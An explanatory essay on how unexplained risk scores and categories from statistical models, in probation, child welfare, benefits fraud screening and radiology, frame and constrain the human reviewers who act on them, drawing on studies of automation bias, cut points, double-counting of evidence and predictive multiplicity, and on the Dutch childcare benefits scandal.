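# Black-box inputs and human decisions: how unexplained model outputs constrain the people who review them

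## What it means to review a score without knowing its reasons

Courts, benefit offices, child welfare agencies, prisons and hospitals often give their staff the output of a statistical model along with a case file. The output may be a number, a label or a suggested action. The reviewer is the staff member who receives the output and is formally responsible for the decision or for checking it. The output is a black-box input if the reviewer gets no usable reasons for it. The model may be secret or too complex to follow, or the agency may not have explained it to the reviewer. Agencies that use such models usually stress that a person still decides, but this assurance means less the more the output has already narrowed that person's decision.

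### From a file to "8 out of 10"

A probation caseworker might have to decide how closely to supervise a man just out of jail. The screen shows a score of "8 out of 10" beside his file.

The score began with data about other people. Someone gathered records of past cases (ages, arrests, missed appointments) and how each case turned out, and a computer searched them for characteristics that correlated with the outcome. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) defines the usual terms in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe. An algorithm is a formal description of a computational procedure, roughly a computer program. The past cases are the training data, the correlations the computer finds in them make up the model, and the outcome of interest is the target variable.

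People choose the target variable, and they often have to use a proxy for what they want to predict. A probation office cares about crime but can count only what reaches its records, such as arrests. In an example from Zuiderveen Borgesius, an employer who wants "good" employees must decide whether that means those who sell the most or those who are never late. Choosing punctuality disadvantages people who live far from work.

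The child welfare agency of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has had to revise what its model predicts. Since 2016, its call screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. The developers started from nearly 77,000 referrals and 800 features of the county's administrative records, according to the county's review of research on its own tool (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The first version predicted whether a judge would order the child's removal from home and whether someone would report the child again. The county later dropped the second prediction because a high score on it could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

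With a model in place, the office can enter a new person's details and get back a score, which is a number the model assigns to the case. In COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment that many US courts and prisons use, the score is a rank. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), from the vendor Northpointe, explains that it compares the person with a group of other offenders. A score of 8 out of 10 means that 20% of the group looks riskier than the person and 70% looks less risky. It does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending, and the caseworker would have to look up how many people with an 8 go on to reoffend. Each agency also selects its own comparison group, so the same answers could produce an 8 in one office and a 7 in another.

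A single score can also be the highest of several. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), a paper on the model's methodology, describes a referral with two children under the original version, which scored from 1 to 20. The older child scored 12 on the removal model and 15 on the repeat-report model, and the younger child scored 7 and 11. The screener saw the highest of the four, 15. From that number alone, a screener could not tell which child it belonged to or that it came from the repeat-report model, which the county later abandoned. The family's score would have been 12 on the removal model alone.

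The category comes next. An agency or vendor creates this label by dividing the scores at fixed points. The COMPAS guide typically treats 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as moderate and 8 to 10 as high, so the man on probation would be "moderate" if his score were one step lower. The US Federal Bureau of Prisons divides a longer scale. Its *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3* classes a man with 40 to 54 points on the general recidivism scale as medium risk and a man with 55 as high. One point can therefore change a man's label, even though men within the medium range can differ by as many as 14. For women, the high category starts at 53.

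Some systems also produce a recommendation, an output that names an action, such as supervise weekly, admit or refuse. Allegheny County ties its recommendations directly to the score. When the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label instead of the number, and the software sets the decision to investigate. When the score is 1 to 12 and every child is aged seven or older, the software sets the decision not to investigate. That setting is a default, the option that takes effect, or that people treat as needing no justification, unless someone acts against it. Supervisors can change it, and if their decision differs from the output, it is an override.

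By the time the caseworker sees the man's score of 8 and makes a decision, other people have chosen which outcome to predict, which group to compare him with and where to set the cutoff.

### Why the reasons are missing

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'* separates three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical training, and models too complex to follow.

Secrecy is the most familiar reason a score goes unexplained. Northpointe, now called Equivant, has disclosed which variables enter each COMPAS scale. The scale for violent reoffending uses five: history of violence, history of noncompliance, problems with work or education, current age, and age at first arrest. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a study for a jail in New Mexico, reports that the statistical weights remain proprietary. A caseworker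 can therefore learn that the man's age counted toward his score of 8, but not how much.

Publishing everything about a model would not help a reader who lacks the training to use it. A statistician can read a regression formula as a full explanation, but most other people would understand little of it. Complexity is a harder obstacle because it affects specialists too. Some models combine so many features, each one's effect depending on the others, that even the engineers who built them cannot explain a single result both briefly and accurately.

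Burrell's three sources of opacity leave out another that may matter most to reviewers. A rule can be simple, and even public, but still opaque to a reviewer who isn't shown it. The federal prison cut points fit on a single page and require only comparing two numbers, but an official who receives only the word "high" isn't given the reasons for it. ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the algorithm in Australia's aged-care assessment tool as rules-based, but the country's Ombudsman still called the tool a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

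Allegheny County is a good test of this fourth source because secrecy is not the obstacle there. The county released a detailed methodology report in 2019, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed call screeners for a 2022 study, which the county's own review summarises. The screeners had received training but still did not know which data went into the score or how the model weighted them. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to see what changed the score, and one asked a researcher to explain the system.

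An earlier survey gives a more favourable picture. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019), an evaluation by a consulting firm that the county hired, found that most screeners understood how the score worked and all of them said they were adequately prepared to use it. Only half were confident that it assessed risk accurately. Screeners worried that the tool could not account for a family's circumstances, such as services that were already helping. The survey and the interviews conflict less than they seem to, because a screener can know that the score summarises county records and estimates the chance of removal without knowing why a particular family got a 15. That general knowledge is useful, but it does not help much in deciding whether to set the 15 aside.

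Whether a score is opaque depends on who is looking at it. A county's data team can understand how a score is produced while the screener who reviews it does not. The remedy also depends on why the score is opaque. Publishing the model's weights addresses secrecy but doesn't help a screener who never sees them. Displaying the rule on screen is easy when the rule is simple, but impossible when nobody can state it briefly.

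### Attention, belief, cost and authority

An output can narrow a decision by shaping what the reviewer looks at, what the reviewer believes, how hard it is to disagree, and what the reviewer is allowed to do. Real systems often combine these four effects, but each can occur alone.

A model directs reviewers' attention when it selects the cases. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that identifies which claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, staff should review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says that staff will make all the decisions. Even if they do, the model will have determined which claimants face a review and which no one notices. Allegheny County deliberately separates its score's effect on attention from its other effects. Once a screener has sent a family for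 investigation, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. The score helps determine which families are investigated but has no direct part in the investigator's conclusions.

Psychologists have studied belief more than the other channels. In anchoring, a number seen first pulls a later estimate toward it. A caseworker who would have rated the man a 5 after reading the file may settle on 6 or 7 after seeing the 8, without deciding to trust the model. Automation bias is broader. It means acting on a wrong automated output, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it, when other available evidence would have shown the error. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) gives the standard names for these two forms, commission error and omission error. Omission errors involve attention at least as much as belief. The paper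 cites a 2012 review of 74 papers by Kate Goddard and colleagues that called automation bias "fairly robust and generic" across fields, including healthcare.

A score can change what a reviewer believes even when the software doesn't fill in a decision. Allegheny's scores from 13 to 17 trigger neither protocol, so the screener sees only the number. If one of these scores changes the outcome, it probably does so by changing what the screener thinks of the family.

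Pressure to agree with a score can change what reviewers do without changing what they believe. Some of the Allegheny screeners interviewed in 2022 felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing with it required. Zuiderveen Borgesius noted in 2018 that officials may follow a computer's advice to minimise their own responsibility, and that some "rubber stamp" a prepared decision for lack of time, context or skill. In the research that Kazim and Tomlinson review, people under heavy mental load could over-rely on an automated system even when they had little trust in it. Training such reviewers to be more sceptical would do little, because they already doubt the system and have no time to act on their doubts.

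A default makes disagreement harder but doesn't settle the outcome. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the default in 61% of "auto screen-in" referrals between December 2016 and November 2018. In the rest, they declined to investigate even though investigation was the preset choice. Staff were far from rubber-stamping the default, though we can't tell from this figure how many of the 61% they would have investigated anyway.

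Even a reviewer who has read everything, is sure the output is wrong and is willing to do the paperwork may lack the authority to override it under the rules. At the Bernalillo County jail, staff can override the security level that COMPAS recommends when aggravating or mitigating circumstances warrant it. The policy lists 14 approved reasons, from threats against staff to developmental disability. An officer whose doubt fits none of them has no listed ground for an override. Severson reports that overrides ran at about 4.8% between 2021 and 2024, within the guidelines of the National Institute of Corrections. The rate could be low because staff agreed with nearly every recommendation, found overriding not worth the trouble, or had objections that were not on the list.

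People sometimes discount models instead of deferring to them, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. In experiments that Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003, participants initially trusted an automated aid. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless someone explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their reliance on the aid, even when that reliance was unwarranted.

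Public officials may be even warier. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three studies in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021, in which a total of 2,854 participants used a numerical prediction to decide whether to renew teachers' contracts. Some were told that an algorithm had produced the number, and others that a person had. Participants did not give the algorithm's number more weight than the human expert's in any of the studies, and in the one with civil servants they gave it less. That study came shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality, among other criteria, to flag claimants for scrutiny. Kazim and Tomlinson therefore treat the result with some caution, because officials who work with a model every day and have no recent scandal in mind may rely on it more.

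## How a score or category frames a case before review begins

A frame is a description of a case that determines which question the reviewer asks and which facts seem relevant. If a probation caseworker first sees a man just out of jail described as "high risk", the caseworker will probably ask how to stop him from reoffending, and his past arrests will seem more important than his new job. If the description were "homeless since release", the caseworker might ask where he could live. Both descriptions could be true, and neither includes a recommendation.

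A frame determines which question the reviewer asks, while a default is the decision the agency gives if nobody acts. A score shown beside a file with no preset decision is only a frame. If the form arrives with "refuse" already ticked, the agency has set a default, even though the tick doesn't describe the applicant. Frames and defaults can have separate effects. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* reports that adding recommendations changed judges' bail decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same.

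### What the model predicts

A model often predicts only part of what the reviewer has to decide. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on the risk tools that criminal courts use to predict rearrest, failure to appear in court or a new conviction. A judge may also care about deterrence or retribution, but has no comparable score for either.

The gap between the predicted outcome and the decision is harder to notice when both have the same name. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a selective US university that gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. The model had learned from past admissions decisions, so a 10 meant that the applicant resembled people the university had admitted before, not that the applicant would do well there. An officer who mistakes the score for a measure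 of merit may repeat any unfairness in earlier decisions.

Framing a case in terms of risk can also be appropriate. Hilton, Harris and colleagues (2005) argue in *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decisionmakers* that good forensic decisions place higher-risk cases under closer supervision than lower-risk ones. If the caseworker is deciding only how often the man should report, risk is the main consideration, but the same score is a much poorer guide to whether he should get help with housing.

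### Cut points and labels

Suppose three people on probation have estimated reoffending risks of 19%, 21% and 80%. The probation office calls everyone below 20% "low risk" and everyone else "high risk".

About 19 in 100 people like the first would reoffend, compared with about 21 in 100 like the second, yet the first is labeled "low" and the second "high". The person at 80% is nearly four times as likely to reoffend as the person at 21%, but has the same label. A caseworker who sees only the labels may search the first two files for whatever explains the difference, and most files contain something that could pass for an explanation.

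A lower cutoff catches more of the people who will reoffend but also flags more who will not. Statistics alone cannot settle that trade-off, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative. Suppose the cutoff is 20%. Let *M* be the harm of leaving someone unsupervised who then reoffends, and *F* the harm of supervising someone who would not have. For a person at exactly 20%, the expected harm of doing nothing is 0.2 × *M* and the expected harm of supervising is 0.8 × *F*. These are equal when *M* is four times *F*, so an office that uses this cutoff is acting as if missing one person who reoffends were as bad as supervising four people unnecessarily. At a cutoff of 50%, the two harms would count equally. A caseworker who sees "high" is relying on someone else's weighing of these harms, usually without knowing what it was.

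Professionals also disagree about what the labels mean. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* reports that their interpretations of "high risk" can vary widely, and that similar tools do not necessarily put the same person in the same category. Some researchers would report only numbers. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, a study of a tool for predicting violence, warns that low, medium and high bands can hide differences in risk and make the predictions less precise.

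In *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a study of how jurors perceive a defendant's risk, participants who were told only that the risk was "medium", without a number, severely overestimated the likelihood of violence. But participants' sentencing and release decisions did not differ by how the risk was presented.

Risk labels can affect people's decisions even when they are also given a number. *Behavioral economic methods to inform infectious disease response* describes an experiment on whether people would attend social events during the COVID-19 pandemic. Labelling an activity high risk roughly halved the odds that they would attend, even when the stated chance of a guest having symptoms was 0%. A low-risk label made no detectable difference. However, participants were choosing for themselves, and a caseworker deciding about someone else might react differently.

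Rewording a number can also affect decisions. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) found that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital when they read that "20 out of 100 patients" like this one would be violent than when they read that the patient was "20% likely" to be violent. People may find it easier to picture 20 patients than a probability, according to *Communicating Violence Risk*, which followed up the finding. Garcia-Retamero (2013) found that the framing of risk messages could bias even experienced professionals, and that presenting the information visually instead of in numbers reduced the bias.

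### Whether a score makes risk count for more

An agency that introduces a risk score expects it to improve the reviewer's estimate of risk. The score could also make the reviewer give risk more weight relative to other aims, such as protecting a defendant's liberty. Either change could lead a judge to detain someone, so comparing decisions made with and without a score cannot show which change occurred. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two. In an earlier study they cite, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a defendant of low socioeconomic status and less likely to incarcerate one of high status, but they might have revised only their estimates of risk, not the weight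 they gave it.

Green and Chen recruited people in the United States through an online work platform in May 2020 and analysed responses from 2,140 of them. About half considered criminal defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans. Within each group, some participants saw a risk score and others did not. Three quarters made decisions (detain or release, reject or approve), and one quarter estimated the risk. Green and Chen kept the two tasks separate because asking decision-makers to estimate risk would have drawn their attention to it. They used the average estimate for each case to approximate how risky the decision-makers thought it was.

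The score was a percentage in steps of ten, with no recommended action. Participants learned what the model predicted, what data it came from and how accurate it was, but not why a particular person had received their score.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants: average estimated risk | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Defendants: detained | 44.5% | 42.1% |
| Loans: average estimated risk | 38.5% | 24.3% |
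| Loans: rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |

The score made the estimates more accurate in both settings. In the loan setting it also sharply lowered the estimates, but the rejection rate hardly changed. If participants had weighed risk as before, many more applicants should have received loans.

To measure the change in weighing, Green and Chen modelled the chance of an unfavourable decision at each level of estimated risk. For defendants, with *r* as the estimated risk in tens of percentage points, they found:

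- without the score: log-odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60*r*
- with the score: log-odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87*r*

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of detention divided by the chance of release. The larger multiplier on *r* means that the same increase in risk raised the log-odds of detention more when participants saw the score. The two lines cross at a risk of about 42%, so seeing the score made participants less likely to detain defendants below that level and more likely to detain those above it. The chance of detention before trial fell by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with an estimated risk of 30% and rose by 8.7 points for one at 60%.

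Green and Chen then used simulations to isolate the effect of this change. It reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants but only 3.0 points for Black defendants, so the racial gap grew by 1.9 points. For loans, participants became more cautious at every common level of risk. An applicant with an estimated risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8% chance with it. In the simulations, rejections rose from 22.2% to 23.2%, but they would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had improved only the estimates.

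The loan result has another possible explanation. The participants who estimated risk could earn a bonus for accuracy, so they had a reason to adopt the score, and the decision-makers did not have that reason. If the decision-makers mostly kept their own higher estimates, the steady rejection rate would mean that they had discounted the score rather than become more cautious. They did not ignore it entirely, since applicants tended to do better the more the score lowered their estimated risk. But the 8.3-point effect depends on both groups having seen the risk the same way.

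Participants don't seem to have noticed any change in themselves. Those who saw the score while making decisions expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who didn't. However, the participants were members of the public working through 30 cases online, and their decisions didn't affect anyone's liberty.

Effects in real institutions look smaller. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the admissions study, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned each of 19,545 applications a score from one of two similarly accurate models. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, but showing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. This is good evidence that the officers did not follow the score closely. It is weaker evidence about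 framing, because every officer saw a score, and seeing any score could have changed what they looked for.

Reviewers can also use a score after they have made up their minds. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings selectively cited risk scores to justify punitive sanctions. *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors' Decisions* (Scurich and Krauss, 2013) found a similar pattern in a simulated hearing on whether to confine a man as a sexual predator. Mock jurors who chose to confine him readily accepted an assessment that pointed to high risk but were much less willing to accept one that pointed to low risk, although the two were identical in substance. People who use a score this way are looking for support, and removing the score might not change their decisions.

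### Errors among cases nobody reviews

A cutoff score can determine whether anyone reads a file at all. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 applications a month and staff check the 100 with the highest scores. They find errors in 40 of them. However carefully staff check those 100 files, they learn nothing about the other 9,900. If only 2% of those contain errors, the office has missed 198, almost five times as many as it caught.

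The missing cases can also make a biased model look accurate. If the model gives higher scores to people from one neighbourhood, staff will check more of their files and find more errors there, even if errors are equally common everywhere. If the office then retrains the model on what staff found, its scores for that neighbourhood may rise further. Checking a random sample of unflagged files would reveal the problem. At an error rate of 2%, staff should find about six errors in a sample of 300, enough to show that many more remain in the unflagged files they didn't check.

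### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax authority used scores to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff would check. About 583,000 households receive the benefit. The state pays it in advance and calculates the final amount later, so families must repay anything they received in error. Because low-income parents can receive up to 96% of their childcare costs, they can also end up with the largest debts.

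The authority's benefits department began using a "risk classification model" in 2013. The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its investigation of the model in July 2020 as *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The department had trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider, to give each application a score between 0 and 1. Each month the 100 applications with the highest scores went to staff for a manual check. The department also told investigators that staff checked, in principle, everything above 0.8 and then the highest scores below it. The system automatically approved applications with low scores, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic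 Machines* (2021).

The model predicted whether an application was incorrect, not whether the parent was dishonest. The department's director told the regulator that the aim was to catch mistakes early and spare families large repayments later. Given that aim, a high score could have led an official to help a parent correct a form. But the department had focused increasingly on fraud since 2011, and Amnesty International reports that officials reviewing high-scoring files could label a parent a fraudster no matter how minor the error.

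The officials did not know why they had received a file. They could not see which indicators had produced the score, and the tax authority confirmed this to the regulator in writing. An official could look for something wrong with the application, but could not check whether the model had flagged it for a good reason.

Applicants who were not Dutch citizens received a higher score, although this alone was not enough to produce a high score. Officials reviewing a file could see the applicant's nationality, but not that the model had already counted it. Foreign parents had to live in the country lawfully to qualify for the benefit. Nationality was a poor proxy for this, and the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The department dropped the citizenship indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict incorrect applications. The regulator, Autoriteit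 Persoonsgegevens, concluded that using the indicator had been unlawful and discriminatory. In 2017 the tax authority had told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The department's director did not correct that statement until 2019.

A high score could delay a family's payments while officials asked for more evidence. Parents who asked what was missing or wrong often got no answer. A missing signature or a late contribution to childcare costs was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid, easily tens of thousands of euros. The authority also used amounts of money as a proxy for intent. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, it automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. The authority also had to recover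 enough from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of finding them.

The model was only one cause of the scandal. It helped determine whom officials investigated, but the repayment rules determined how much a family owed for a small mistake, and would have been just as harsh on families selected at random. Officials also singled out people by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Nobody had officials review the same files with and without a high score, so it is unclear how much the score itself changed their judgment.

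A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents wrongly accused of fraud had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the Dutch cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised each of these parents at least €30,000. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims and 19,000 of them had received compensation. The data protection regulator later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the tax authority's handling of nationality data, according to the Dutch technology news site Computable. Profiling benefit claimants for fraud is still disputed. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

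## Why an unexplained score is hard to weigh against other evidence

A caseworker who sees that a man has a score of 8 out of 10 usually knows other things about him. Perhaps he lost his flat last week, or his sister has offered him a job. The caseworker has to combine these facts with the score, which is hard without knowing what went into the score.

The legal scholar Tatiana Cutts (2023), in *Supervising Automated Decisions*, draws a strong conclusion from this difficulty. The argument runs as follows:

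1. A reviewer should give a score the weight it deserves as evidence.
2. That weight depends on which facts the score already includes and on how reliable it is for this particular case.
3. A reviewer who doesn't get the reasons for the score knows neither of these things.
4. The reviewer will therefore give the score too much weight, give it too little, or simply follow it.

Cutts concludes that using opaque statistical software to decide how to treat people is unjustified, "however involved humans are along the way". This applies to simple rule-based programs as well as machine learning, as long as the reasons for their outputs stay hidden. Cutts rejects the common view that doubts about a tool matter less if a person makes the final decision. Wisconsin's Supreme Court took that view of COMPAS.

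Most people would agree that evidence should get the weight it deserves, but the claims about what a reviewer can know, and what follows from not knowing it, are more open to dispute.

### Counting the same fact twice

Suppose that 10% of people on probation reoffend within a year, and that the probation office closely supervises anyone whose risk is above 40%. The model puts a man in the "high" category. In past cases, this label multiplied the odds of reoffending by 4. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, or a risk of about 31%.

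The caseworker also knows that the man has just lost his home. Taken alone, this fact multiplies the odds by 3. The right decision depends on whether the model used it, which nobody has told the caseworker. If the model did not use the fact, it is the caseworker's private information. The odds rise to 12 to 9, a risk of about 57%, and the man needs close supervision. If the model did use the fact, it is already part of the "high" label, so multiplying by 3 would count it twice. The risk then stays near 31%, below the threshold.

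In an intermediate case, the model has no housing data but uses missed appointments, which may be more common among people without a home. Losing his home would then raise the man's odds, but by less than a factor of 3. A risk of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, so the loss would have to multiply the odds by at least 1.5 to justify close supervision. The caseworker could not tell whether it did, even with a complete list of the model's inputs.

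The caseworker could still make a sensible guess. If the model is equally likely to have used the fact or left it out, the average of the two risks is 44%, which is enough for close supervision. The average is above 40% whenever the chance that the model left the fact out is more than about 35%. So a reviewer who isn't given the model's reasons can still weigh the score with care instead of just following it. But the guess needs some basis, and a caseworker who always acted on it would closely supervise many men whose risk was only 31%.

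Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse what happens when reviewers ignore the overlap between their own information and the AI's. For example, a doctor might add test results to an AI recommendation without realising that the AI has already used them. In their mathematical model, an output that contains real information can make such a person's decisions worse. When the overlap is small, the output improves the doctor's decisions. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes them worse and a sufficiently strong one improves them. When it is large, the output adds little that the doctor doesn't know, and double-counting is so harmful that either the doctor or the AI would do better alone.

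### When it is safest to use only one source

If a reviewer has no idea how two pieces of evidence overlap, the safest choice may be to ignore one of them. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) prove this in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* for decisions with two possible states of the world and two possible actions. A caseworker faces this kind of decision when choosing whether to closely supervise a man who either will or won't reoffend.

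In their example of a Covid treatment, half of the patients have Covid and half have flu. Treating a Covid patient gains 30 points, and treating a flu patient loses 20. 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients have a cough, while 50% of Covid patients and 10% of flu patients have a fever. Treating everyone with a cough gains an average of ½ × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 points per patient. Treating everyone with a fever gains 6.5.

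No rule can guarantee more than the 8.5 points that come from looking only at the cough, because nobody knows how often the two symptoms occur together. Treating everyone who has either symptom could earn between 7.5 and 10 points, depending on the overlap. For the caseworker, the equivalent would be to rely on either the score or the rest of the file, whichever is the better guide by itself.

This result concerns guarding against the worst case. A caseworker with a fair idea of the overlap could do better on average by using both. The result also changes when there are more than two actions. If doctors also have a treatment for flu, they do best to use the cough to decide on one treatment and the fever to decide on the other. A probation office could use the score to set the level of supervision and the caseworker's knowledge to decide what help the man needs.

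Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider a person and an algorithm whose probabilities are both calibrated, which means that of the cases they rate at 70%, 70% turn out positive. They prove that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes-or-no decision, such as averaging them or following the more confident party, will sometimes be less accurate than either party alone, unless it essentially always follows the same party. Such a rule can side with the other party only when that party is completely certain. A reviewer can therefore safely correct an obvious error, but in an ordinary disagreement can't tell from the two probabilities whom to trust. That requires knowing how often each party is right when they disagree.

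### Equally accurate models, different scores

A reviewer who knows exactly which facts a score includes still needs to know how reliable it is for the person under review, and the model's overall accuracy doesn't show that. Suppose two models each classify 800 of 1,000 people correctly, but the 200 people each gets wrong are different. The models then disagree about 400 people. An office choosing between them on accuracy would have no reason to prefer either, yet its choice would determine how those 400 people are labeled.

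Competing models, meaning ones that perform almost equally well on the same task, can disagree about some of the same people. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity. Even models that make the same yes-or-no predictions can differ in their risk estimates. Watson-Daniels and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, give an example in which two such models estimate one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. A caseworker who saw only the 9.3% estimate would probably treat it as firm.

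More recent work suggests that the size of the problem varies a good deal. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) tested models on several medical tasks and found that those with statistically indistinguishable performance could make conflicting predictions for the same patient. Some patients were more affected than others, and models with greater capacity conflicted less because they were more accurate. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found many similarly accurate models for predicting whether inmates would reoffend, but the models did not necessarily disagree severely about individual inmates. Singh and Castillo propose resolving conflicts by giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, which worked well in their tests.

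An agency can measure multiplicity, the disagreement among good models about the same person, instead of assuming it is severe. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that when good models strongly disagree about a person, they arguably cannot make a reliable prediction for that person, and that auditors may be able to check for this. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same records can all miss the same fact and agree on the wrong answer.

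This complicates the argument that a reviewer needs reasons for a score. An explanation of a score describes only the model that produced it, and Marx and colleagues note that competing models may lead to contradictory explanations. A caseworker who learned that equally good models gave the man scores from 9% to 40% would know more about the score's reliability than one who learned why one model gave him 9%.

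### How radiologists weighed an AI's predictions

The most detailed evidence on how professionals combine an unexplained probability with their own judgment comes from radiology. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimate the probability that each patient had particular conditions. For some readings they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI model's probabilities, or both. Some radiologists read the same X-rays with and without the AI, either at least two weeks apart or one reading after the other.

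The AI was a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition but no explanation. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when the AI was unsure or when the radiologists were already confident that a condition was absent. Clinical history reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%, so they did have useful information that the AI never saw.

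To find out what was going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source:

log-odds of the final judgment = 0.88 × log-odds of their own judgment + 0.26 × log of the AI's factor

The AI's factor is how much its prediction should multiply the odds, like the 4 in the probation example. Ideally, both weights would be 1 and the factor would count only what the AI added to the radiologist's own reading. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight. The formula fitted their answers best when the researchers assumed that the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as entirely separate from their own, even though the two overlapped because both came from the same X-ray.

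The case of the man on probation shows how the two mistakes interact. Before looking at the label, the caseworker would put his risk at 25%, because losing his home triples odds of 1 to 9. Adding the "high" label with the radiologists' weights raises that estimate to about 35%, whether or not the model had already used the loss of his home. The correct figure is about 31% if the model had used it and 57% if it had not. If close supervision required a risk of at least 40%, the man would not get it in either case, even though a 57% risk would qualify him.

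The experiment does not show that opacity caused these mistakes. The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, and they had seen figures on its accuracy and 50 examples of its output. If they still ignored the overlap, telling reviewers what a model uses may not be enough to prevent such mistakes.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) reports more encouraging results from forecasting. In one experiment, people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to give the algorithm the same weight every time, whether or not they had valuable information that it lacked, and this increased their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25%, even though its workings remained hidden. Perhaps it is easier to notice that an algorithm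 lacks a fact about a product than to judge how much two readings of one image have in common.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) compared people who had information about an AI with people who had none. They showed 377 US residents photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Participants then saw an AI's prediction that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and could revise their answers. About half had learned how the developers trained the AI and how often it was right, while the rest had no such information.

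Both groups hardly changed their answers when the AI confirmed a confident belief and changed them most when it contradicted one. General information about accuracy did not alter this pattern, though neither group learned why the AI judged a particular face as it did. The type of formula that Agarwal and colleagues used fitted these revisions less well than rules in which people move part of the way toward a belief that agrees with the AI. The weights of 0.26 and 0.88 are therefore unlikely to hold for every kind of reviewer and output.

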